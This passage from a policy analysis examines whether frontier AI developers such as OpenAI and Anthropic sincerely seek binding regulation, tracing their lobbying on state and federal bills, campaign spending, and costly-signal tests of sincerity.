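A company may also want a federal law because it fears state laws. Under federal preemption, a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, as the cigarette makers' law did. Suppose a developer sees a 60 percent chance of state laws that would cost it $100 million a year. A mild federal law that overrides them and costs $20 million a year would save it $40 million a year on average, and the developer could truthfully say it supports regulation.

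A company with this motive would insist on preemption. Amodei's November plan does not fit that pattern, because it would leave states free to be stricter. OpenAI's position is harder to classify. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI pushed for mandatory national requirements while continuing to support state legislation that "strengthens the broader AI safety ecosystem", a condition that lets OpenAI decide which state bills qualify.

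Voluntary standards can have the same effect as a weak law if they persuade officials that no law is necessary. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies use their safety work this way. Evaluations and alignment techniques may reduce danger, but companies can also cite them when steering regulators towards standards that the industry controls. The White House Accord, which carries no penalty, looks like an example. Yew and Judge reason from the techniques and how companies present them, and do not measure how often officials dropped a stricter rule as a result.

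A developer can also profit from delay. If a law would cost it $100 million a year, putting the law off for five years while countries discuss a global body saves it $500 million, even if the talks eventually succeed. The developer never has to oppose regulation in public. Altman's international forum and Anthropic's multi-country pause could both delay a law in this way. Yet a sincere developer would also want a global rule, because a national one would not bind foreign rivals. Support for a national law in the meantime distinguishes a sincere developer from one that is stalling, and Amodei proposed such a law the same month.

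The race with China gives companies a constant reason to put off regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win this race. Some companies that ask for limits have encouraged this belief. In March 2025, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of the global competition. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but the ban did not become law.

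Abiri accepts national security as the goal but rejects three assumptions behind the case for deregulation: that it would produce a lasting lead, that rules would slow companies considerably, and that the lead would make the country safer. On the first, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so any extra speed would bring only a brief advantage. This evidence also helps opponents of a slowdown, because a country with a small lead could lose it quickly by pausing alone.

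Much of the research on whether rules slow companies down concerns environmental regulation, where Abiri finds that good rules often encouraged innovation. That is reassuring about safety tests and disclosure, but it has little bearing on a limit on speed, which is meant to slow companies down.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts mainly feared that companies would prevent regulation, weaken it, or skew it toward some goals at the expense of others. They worried less about barriers to entry. The table shows the channels of influence they mentioned most.

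| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | They press officials for particular policies | 13 |
| Academic capture | They influence researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | They control what officials learn about the technology | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to prestigious companies and people | 7 |
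| Media capture | They influence press coverage | 7 |

These counts measure how many experts named a channel, not how well it works. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) has since examined part of the problem, using 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have cited more of it than anyone else's.

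Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But people comment after an agency has chosen its questions, and most of the experts in Wei's study thought companies had their influence earlier.

### Warnings as advertising

A developer that warns about the danger of its models also tells customers and investors how powerful those models are. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the figures in Anthropic's June post served both purposes. Besides Claude's share of the coding, the post reported that engineers were adding about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, and that an unreleased model had made other code run 52 times faster. Such figures would help any company attract investors before a share sale.

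Altman had already called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". In the Irish Examiner's *Anthropic call for AI pause a 'clever marketing trick'*, Abeba Birhane, who studies AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, used that phrase for the June post. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had recently been Trump's AI czar, had earlier accused the company of a "regulatory capture agenda", and that the company rejects this description.

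Anthropic had filed to go public three days before the post, which added to the suspicion. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and professor emeritus at New York University, wrote on X that the post was "an incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric — perfectly timed for the IPO". He predicted that Anthropic would keep hinting at China and rush ahead. In a Substack article quoted by Futurism, he called the post a "bait and switch" because it warned about machines escaping control but showed only faster coding by people who were still in charge.

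Marcus was right that Anthropic gave up nothing when it made the offer. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company was not calling for a pause, only for systems that would allow one. Its only firm commitments were to research and discussions. *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, accuses AI companies of signalling "safety to one room, acceleration to the next".

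The date of the post is weaker evidence, because Anthropic warns often. In April it withheld Mythos Preview from the public as too dangerous, and in early May its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at about 60 percent. If a company issues one major warning a month, any given event has about an even chance of falling within a week of one. A commentary from the National University of Singapore reasonably concludes that the filing deserves scrutiny but isn't "necessarily disqualifying".

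Marcus (2026) reports in *It doesn’t look Anthropic’s IPO is going to save the tech industry* that the shares began trading on November 19. That was more than five months after the post, a long time for any advertising effect to last. Amodei proposed a legal speed limit eleven days after the listing. By then the company had already sold its shares, and the new owners could sell theirs in response, so the proposal is hard to explain as preparation for the sale.

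Warnings can also backfire. On June 9, Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all users who were not US nationals, including its own foreign employees, and the company withdrew both models from every customer. Fudan University suggests that officials may have believed the June post. The order cited national security, so there is no direct evidence of this, but a company that repeatedly calls its products dangerous risks convincing a government that they are.

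### Limits on entry and limits on leaders

Several critics thought a pause would simply preserve Anthropic's lead. Francesco Bianchi, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote that it was "very convenient for a market leader to ask to freeze the status quo". *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, adds that Anthropic would keep taking in billions of dollars in revenue while its competitors stood still. But depending on the kind of limit, the leader may also be the first company it stops.

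Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading firm's best model scores 100 on a capability test, its rival's scores 90, and each firm's best score rises by 20 points a year.

| Rule for one year | Leader's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 110 |
| Everyone stops | 100 | 90 |
| Nobody may exceed 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Everyone improves at half speed | 110 | 100 |

A ceiling at the leader's level eliminates its lead. A general stop preserves the lead for as long as the stop lasts, which is worth most to a leader that expected to lose it. The investor Jen Zhu Scott claimed that Anthropic was in that position because it was running out of computing power and energy. If both firms slow to half speed, the gap stays at 10 points, but the rival needs a year to cover it instead of six months. The leader gives up the better product it could have sold, but its current product stays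 ahead for longer.

In its June post, Anthropic asked for labs to "stop under the same conditions", which could mean a general stop or a common ceiling. Bianchi's suspicion was therefore reasonable, but nobody could confirm it without knowing the conditions.

The requests that developers have made, or that critics fear, would fall on different companies.

| Rule | Who would feel it most |
|---|---|
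| Fixed testing costs for every developer | Small developers |
| Ban on publishing open weights | Open-weight developers and their users |
| Crackdown on distillation | Companies catching up with the leaders |
| Tests above a high computing threshold | The leaders, and newcomers to the frontier |
| Ceiling on capability | The leader first |
| Wait before using a new model for research | Whoever has the newest model |

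In June, Anthropic's own conduct was closer to the top of this list than the bottom. Evans (2026) reports that the release notes for its new models described measures that made Claude less helpful with building frontier models, and that users would not be able to see when these took effect. Anthropic could still use its best model for that work. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, opposes a slowdown, but he set a fair test for companies that want one. In a thread quoted by Willison, he objected that if such a company has the best model, it should ensure its own organization "can't use it".

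By November, Anthropic had moved some way towards passing it. Its 14-day wait restrains its own research a little, and the longer wait that Amodei wants written into law would restrain whichever company was ahead. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who doubts that self-improvement will lead to a sudden leap, would also regulate the leaders' research. In a note on Substack, he argues that fully automated self-improvement is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a model uses. Such a rule would not affect a start-up that cannot automate its research.

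None of this settles whether a rule is good. Sacks dismissed Amodei's proposed agency as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that it would cause long queues and give China an advantage. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune (2026) replied with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn added that this had become less true since California passed its frontier AI law.

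Sacks's better argument is that AI is "too powerful to centralize". A rule that kept newcomers out could enrich the leading companies, and it would leave those few with great power over prices and perhaps over politics. But it might also reduce the risk of catastrophe, which in Gan's model is lower with fewer labs.

Opponents of regulation have interests as well. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Nvidia, which signed the open-weights letter, sells the chips that run open models. Tran and colleagues cite political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule is not captured just because it matches one group's wishes. A critic also has to show that the public would have been better off under a different rule, as it might have been if Congress had banned cigarette commercials but kept the anti-smoking messages.

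Legislators can judge each of a company's proposals separately. They could adopt Amodei's waiting period, which would restrain Anthropic whenever it was ahead, and require separate evidence for a crackdown on distillation, which would mostly restrain its competitors.

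## What developers did when legislatures considered binding bills

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all called for regulation of frontier AI, and each has tried to soften or stop at least one binding bill. Anthropic usually asked for changes and then supported the amended version. OpenAI often wanted a different government to make the rule, while Google and Meta more often opposed bills outright or left the opposition to trade associations.

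A company can dislike a bill's wording without objecting to being bound. Signs that it would accept being bound include proposing another binding text and supporting the bill once legislators made the changes it wanted.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act placed heavy duties, such as record-keeping and human oversight, on AI systems with "high-risk" uses like hiring. Lawmakers then had to decide whether a general-purpose model, which customers can put to almost any use, should count as high-risk in itself.

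OpenAI sent EU officials a white paper in September 2022 arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It also asked lawmakers to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images people might mistake for human work, because it thought the EU AI Act's labelling rules were enough. TIME published the white paper in June 2023. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved that month did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk.

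OpenAI's white paper came eight months before Altman told the US Senate that he favoured licences, so the company did not take the two positions at the same time. But about a week after his testimony, he said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act and would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. He withdrew the threat two days later.

OpenAI objected only to the Act's heavier category, and it told TIME that it supported separate duties for the most general models. It avoided that category in the final Act but is still legally bound by such duties. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations generally have to assess and reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

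### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as an attack causing mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

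Anthropic offered in July to support the bill if Wiener changed it. It objected mainly to a planned state agency and to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It preferred to hold developers liable for catastrophes they had not taken reasonable care to prevent. In August, Wiener dropped the agency and largely limited financial penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

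Anthropic's objection to the drafting was real, since it specified the changes it wanted and moved towards support when it got most of them. But those changes also made the bill less binding by reducing the scope to penalise a developer before a disaster.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 even after it was amended. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision, and that Congress had shown little sign of acting. OpenAI did not propose any state wording it would accept, so its letter reads as opposition to being bound by California, regardless of whether it would have accepted a binding federal law.

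Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta feared that developers who published open models would be liable for what other people did with them. Musk, whose company xAI would have been covered by the bill, said it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, some of them from companies that were lobbying against its passage.

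The legislature passed SB 1047 in August and Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. His reasons overlap only a little with OpenAI's, and it is hard to tell how much the companies' opposition influenced him.

### The EU code of practice and SB 53

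The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign. The code gives signers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed, though Google warned that the Act and the code might slow European AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

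OpenAI soon used its signature in a dispute in California, where Wiener had introduced a milder bill, SB 53. In a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He argued that duplicate rules would burden American companies while Chinese ones ignored state law.

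The EU route is stricter than the federal one. The EU can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act, but OpenAI's testing agreement with the federal government was voluntary. Under Lehane's proposal, a company could have met its duties to California through an agreement that nobody could force it to renew.

Besides making large frontier developers follow their published safety frameworks, SB 53 requires them to report serious incidents and protect employees who report dangers. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025), a committee analysis, lists several of the changes:

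- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost the whistleblower protections that employees kept.
- Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models that they used only internally, and would give confidential summaries to the state's emergency office instead.

The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The third change matters for any limit on self-improvement because self-improvement can begin before a model is released.

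According to the analysis, Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Terms.Law (2026) notes that no other major lab endorsed it. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

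Nathan Calvin of Encode AI accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53 during the debate. According to Fortune, he alleged that the company used its court battle with Musk as a pretext for targeting critics, including Encode, which OpenAI implied Musk was secretly funding. Kwon defended the company's subpoena to Encode as a way to learn who was funding the group's intervention in that case. The subpoena and the lobbying happened at about the same time, but the timing does not show that OpenAI meant one to help the other.

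### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores, in June 2025. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would also have required independent audits.

That month, Jack Clark of Anthropic said the bill seemed too broad and might hurt smaller companies, which Bores disputed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December, after negotiating changes that removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audit requirement disappeared during months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", but does not say which companies asked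 for its removal.

The amended Act closely follows SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it and also called for a federal law. By then the Act no longer limited what they could release, so their support is weak evidence of whether they would have accepted the original ban.

### Illinois

In April 2026, OpenAI backed Illinois bill SB 3444, under which a frontier developer would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, Fortune (2026) reports. The protection extended to cases where AI enabled the use of biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic opposed the bill.

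SB 3444 would have weakened one of the few existing constraints on developers, because a developer that cannot be sued for a catastrophe has less reason to prevent one. Lehane later called OpenAI's blanket support for the bill an oversight and said the liability shield had never reflected the company's position, according to ClawdBytes' *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* (2026).

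OpenAI then endorsed a different bill, SB 315, as did Anthropic. The bill requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and have an outside auditor check their compliance every year. NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST* (2026) asked Governor JB Pritzker to veto the bill or at least strike out the audit clause. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed it too, arguing that certified auditors and agreed methods did not yet exist.

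Legislators addressed part of this objection by clarifying who could act as an auditor and moving the deadline from 2027 to 2028. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the changes drew on requests from Anthropic, a safety group, a state agency and Senate Republicans. Pritzker signed the bill in July. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

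OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 is more significant than its welcome of the RAISE Act, because SB 315 required an audit that associations of other technology companies still opposed. But the audit checks a company only against its own promises, so a developer with a vague framework can pass easily. NYU Stern notes that several published frameworks are too vague to audit.

### Massachusetts

A proposal in Massachusetts would let outsiders judge the danger itself. In July 2026, the state Senate added frontier AI provisions to an economic development bill. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) sets out the main duties:

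- A large developer would publish a report on the catastrophic risks of its models and update it at least every 180 days. The report would also cover internal models much more capable than any it had released.
- An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer was complying with most of the law's other transparency rules.
- Independent evaluators would assess the models at least every 120 days, with access to the most capable ones and to unredacted documents.
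- The evaluators would examine how far the models could automate AI research, say whether they disagreed with the developer's risk estimates, and publish their findings.

Ryan (2026) points out in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state could not use the findings to stop AI development. The provisions are therefore much weaker than a speed limit, but they would supply information needed for one.

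Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. The company had less to lose than some rivals, since its February safety policy already promised regular risk reports. Google objected that no testing standards existed yet, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information. Two trade associations, CCIA and SIIA, had opposed an earlier version of the bill on July 1.

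On August 18 and 19, OpenAI wrote to the legislators negotiating the final Massachusetts bill and asked them to copy Illinois instead. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart every few months. He told Ryan that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people. But the evaluation clauses do not require a developer to wait for a report before releasing a model, so any delay would have to come from assisting the evaluators.

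In July, OpenAI explained its position more fully in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane describes a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress can later turn into a national standard. He supports safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. But he thinks states should not manage national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews, because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems.

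Lehane's point about classified information is persuasive for some tests, such as those involving biological weapons. It is less persuasive against the Massachusetts text, under which private evaluators would do the technical work and the attorney general would mainly set standards for their qualifications. Federal law also required no such evaluations, so waiting for a federal system meant doing without compulsory ones in the meantime.

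Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists and trade associations "to do the very opposite". Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat audit proposals in states including Massachusetts. In the letters, OpenAI asked legislators to replace an evaluation of danger with a check on paperwork, which supports the charge of weakening. But the letters do not show that OpenAI tried to defeat audits altogether, because the Illinois model it recommended requires one. Bores also has a stake in the dispute, as OpenAI's president had helped fund a campaign against him.

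The Massachusetts House passed its version of the bill without any frontier AI provisions. The two chambers had not agreed by early December. The bill will lapse if they do not pass a common text by January 5, 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

### Attempts to override the states

In March 2025, while states were debating these bills, OpenAI and Google urged the White House to support federal preemption of state AI laws. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that Anthropic and Microsoft did not mention preemption in their submissions.

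The House then passed its ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. American Edge, a lobbying group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, bought advertisements supporting it. Amodei publicly opposed the ban as too blunt, and members of a Massachusetts legislative committee wrote to Congress to oppose it. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill. Supporters later tried and failed to attach preemption of state AI laws to a defence bill.

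This ban would have been much worse for binding rules than a weak federal law, because it would have blocked state limits without replacing them. Later proposals offered something in return. A bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026 combined federal duties with a three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

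Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Trahan's office says the bill would override state law only on the catastrophic risks it covers, leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety and privacy. The bill would probably still displace the Massachusetts evaluations.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two tiers. A large developer, with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, would publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A very large developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also have a federally licensed organisation judge whether its safeguards were adequate. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

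The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass despite a considerable risk of disaster, much of which the public would bear. The bill also lets officials use regulation to raise the thresholds for coverage but not to lower them. If cheaper training methods let smaller companies build dangerous models, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

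| Law or bill | What outsiders would check | How often | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No audit required | – | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No audit required | – | Signed |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Whether a developer follows its own framework | Yearly from 2028 | Signed |
| Massachusetts Senate provisions | Compliance, and how dangerous the models are | Yearly for compliance, every 120 days for danger | Under negotiation |
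| FRONTIER Act | Compliance, and whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate | Yearly for compliance, with further assessments of safeguards | Not passed |

In September, Lehane endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act at a meeting with lawmakers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal bill requiring outside assessments. The endorsement made OpenAI's case against Massachusetts more credible because the company had now backed at least part of a real federal alternative, though it remained free to oppose the rest of the bill.

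The endorsement did not advance the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill after it was referred to committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Campaign money

Developers and their executives also tried to influence who would write the laws. In August 2025, Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates in the United States, provided they do not coordinate with them. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would support friendly candidates from both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding back the industry.

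Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025, and another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. The money was their own, not OpenAI's. But Fortune reports that Lehane, who directs OpenAI's policy work, is considered a force behind Leading the Future, so it is harder to separate the company's politics from its executives' politics than it would seem from the donor records.

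In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million of company money to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safety rules and works with its own super PACs. Meta had committed about $65 million of company money to its own political groups by early 2026, mainly for state elections.

By April, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That total is self-reported, while filings give a more reliable account of the network's spending. However, the network also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

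Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to The Intercept's analysis of federal filings, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of this, $21.3 million, or 42 percent, went to supporting or opposing Bores, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a New York seat in Congress. A Public First super PAC supported him, and Leading the Future opposed him.

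Bores lost in June, but his defeat did not clearly show how voters felt about AI regulation. Fortune (2026) cites a survey in which AI ranked 29th among 39 issues for voters, although it had risen in importance faster than any other. Other legislators may still have learned from the race that sponsoring an AI safety law could attract millions of dollars in opposition spending. Bores thought the spending had made AI a more prominent issue.

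Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans the industry's groups backed in the general election lost. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Democrats did well across the country that night, so many of these candidates might have lost whatever their views on AI.

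White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on all general election races by October 26, so most of that money probably came from the crypto industry.

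*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how the groups could still claim success. They won every race where their candidate was already certain to win. Those wins improved their overall record but didn't show that their money had changed anything.

### The bills after the elections

If both chambers don't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will expire and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new Congress to want stricter AI laws but notes that they would have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so supporters of a binding limit would need many Republican votes or Trump's agreement.

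In December 2026, a new California bill, the Assure Act, proposed putting outside safety auditors inside major AI companies. According to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026), it would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. Amodei had asked governments in September to require evaluators inside every frontier developer, and the bill would put much the same idea into state law.

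## How to tell self-binding from strategic positioning

When a developer supports one binding bill and tries to weaken the next, legislators may wonder whether it wants to be bound at all. They cannot observe its motives, but they can ask whether an insincere company would have acted the same way. Here, a sincere company is one that would accept a limit on itself for the sake of safety even if it lost money, while an insincere one wants only the goodwill or commercial advantage that comes from asking to be bound.

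### Costly signals

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how an action can reveal what a statement cannot. In Spence's example, some workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, but employers cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the more productive workers 0.5 and the less productive workers 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A more productive worker will spend 0.75 on education to earn 1 more, but a less productive worker won't, because the same education would cost 1.5. Employers can then identify the more productive workers by their education, even if it taught them nothing useful.

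Such an action is a costly signal because it reveals sincerity by being too expensive for an insincere actor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety measure earns any developer $1 billion in goodwill, and that a sincere developer also values the reduced danger at $3 billion. If the measure costs $0.5 billion, both kinds of developer adopt it. If it costs $2 billion, only the sincere one does. If it costs $5 billion, neither does, so refusing at that price isn't evidence of bad faith.

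Safety measures can earn a developer considerable goodwill. In his November essay, Amodei writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. This is a good argument for visible safety measures, but Anthropic gives up less by adopting them than it appears to, which makes them weaker signals of self-binding.

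An observer can estimate roughly how much an action should count as evidence of sincerity. In a hypothetical group of 100 sincere companies and 100 insincere ones, if 90 of the sincere companies and 80 of the insincere ones make a vague call for regulation, 90 of the 170 callers are sincere, or 53 percent. If 60 sincere companies and 10 insincere ones back a bill that could stop their own training, 60 of the 70 backers are sincere, or 86 percent.

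| Action | Sincere firms that take it | Insincere firms that take it | Chance of sincerity if a firm takes it | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a vague call for regulation | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Backing a bill that could stop its own training | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

The result also depends on the observer's starting estimate. Someone who initially thought that only one company in five was sincere would, after seeing a company back the bill, put the probability that it was sincere at 60 percent rather than 86 percent.

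Nobody knows the real percentages, and they change with circumstances. If a bill looks certain to fail, backing it carries little risk, and perhaps 40 of the insincere companies would do so. Backing it would then raise the estimate only to 60 percent. This is a reason not to read too much into OpenAI's support for parts of the FRONTIER Act, which has not left committee. According to *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023), a signal can also lose its meaning once companies know that others reward it. Any published list of tests, including the six below, has this weakness.

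### What the company asks for

One test is whether the rule would constrain the company now. A company that wanted only goodwill would prefer a rule that took effect years later or covered products it never meant to sell. Amodei's proposed waiting period passes this test. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had said weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. A rule against using new models for that research would therefore affect it at once. But the test can mislead, because a rule that constrains the company may hurt its rivals more.

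Legislators can also check whether the request specifies a threshold, an enforcer and a penalty. A company can support "appropriate limits" for years while opposing every actual limit, but that becomes awkward once it has said what the limit should be. Amodei wants the wait to start at perhaps 60 to 90 days and would let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. It would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", which leaves open which models count. OpenAI's November request is vaguer. It specifies perplexity as a measure but gives no number, enforcer or penalty.

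A developer may make a vague request in good faith when nobody knows where the threshold belongs, and a precise request can still be for weak rules, as critics said of a bill that Anthropic drafted.

### What it asks for in private

In June 2026, Amodei publicly asked for the government to have the power to block any model that posed unacceptable risks. On October 16, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

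Private lobbying is often better evidence than a public essay, because a company has limited influence with legislators and will probably use it for what it wants most. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

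Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the June proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices. He said it left out some things the company would like in law. Some of the pacing ideas were too new to be ready. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that nobody circulates an ideal bill, but thought offering this one as late as September was a very bad sign.

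Cimino's reply explains the missing speed limit well, since Amodei had called for one only that month. It is less convincing on the high bar for blocking a model, because the June proposal already included the power to block one. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for more than he had in June, including power to block internal training. He may have listened to the critics or wanted to repair the company's reputation. The text Anthropic's lobbyists take to the new Congress should help show which.

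This test can be unfair. A company may offer a weak bill because it thinks a stronger one cannot pass, or oppose a bill with a good aim because it is badly drafted. The test also depends on which drafts happen to leak, and the other developers may have circulated weaker ones that nobody published.

### OpenAI's pause

Accepting a burden before rivals do is another sign of sincerity, because a company interested only in advantage would wait for them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, without waiting for rivals. When it disclosed this on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many training and evaluation jobs involving Astra, its next model.

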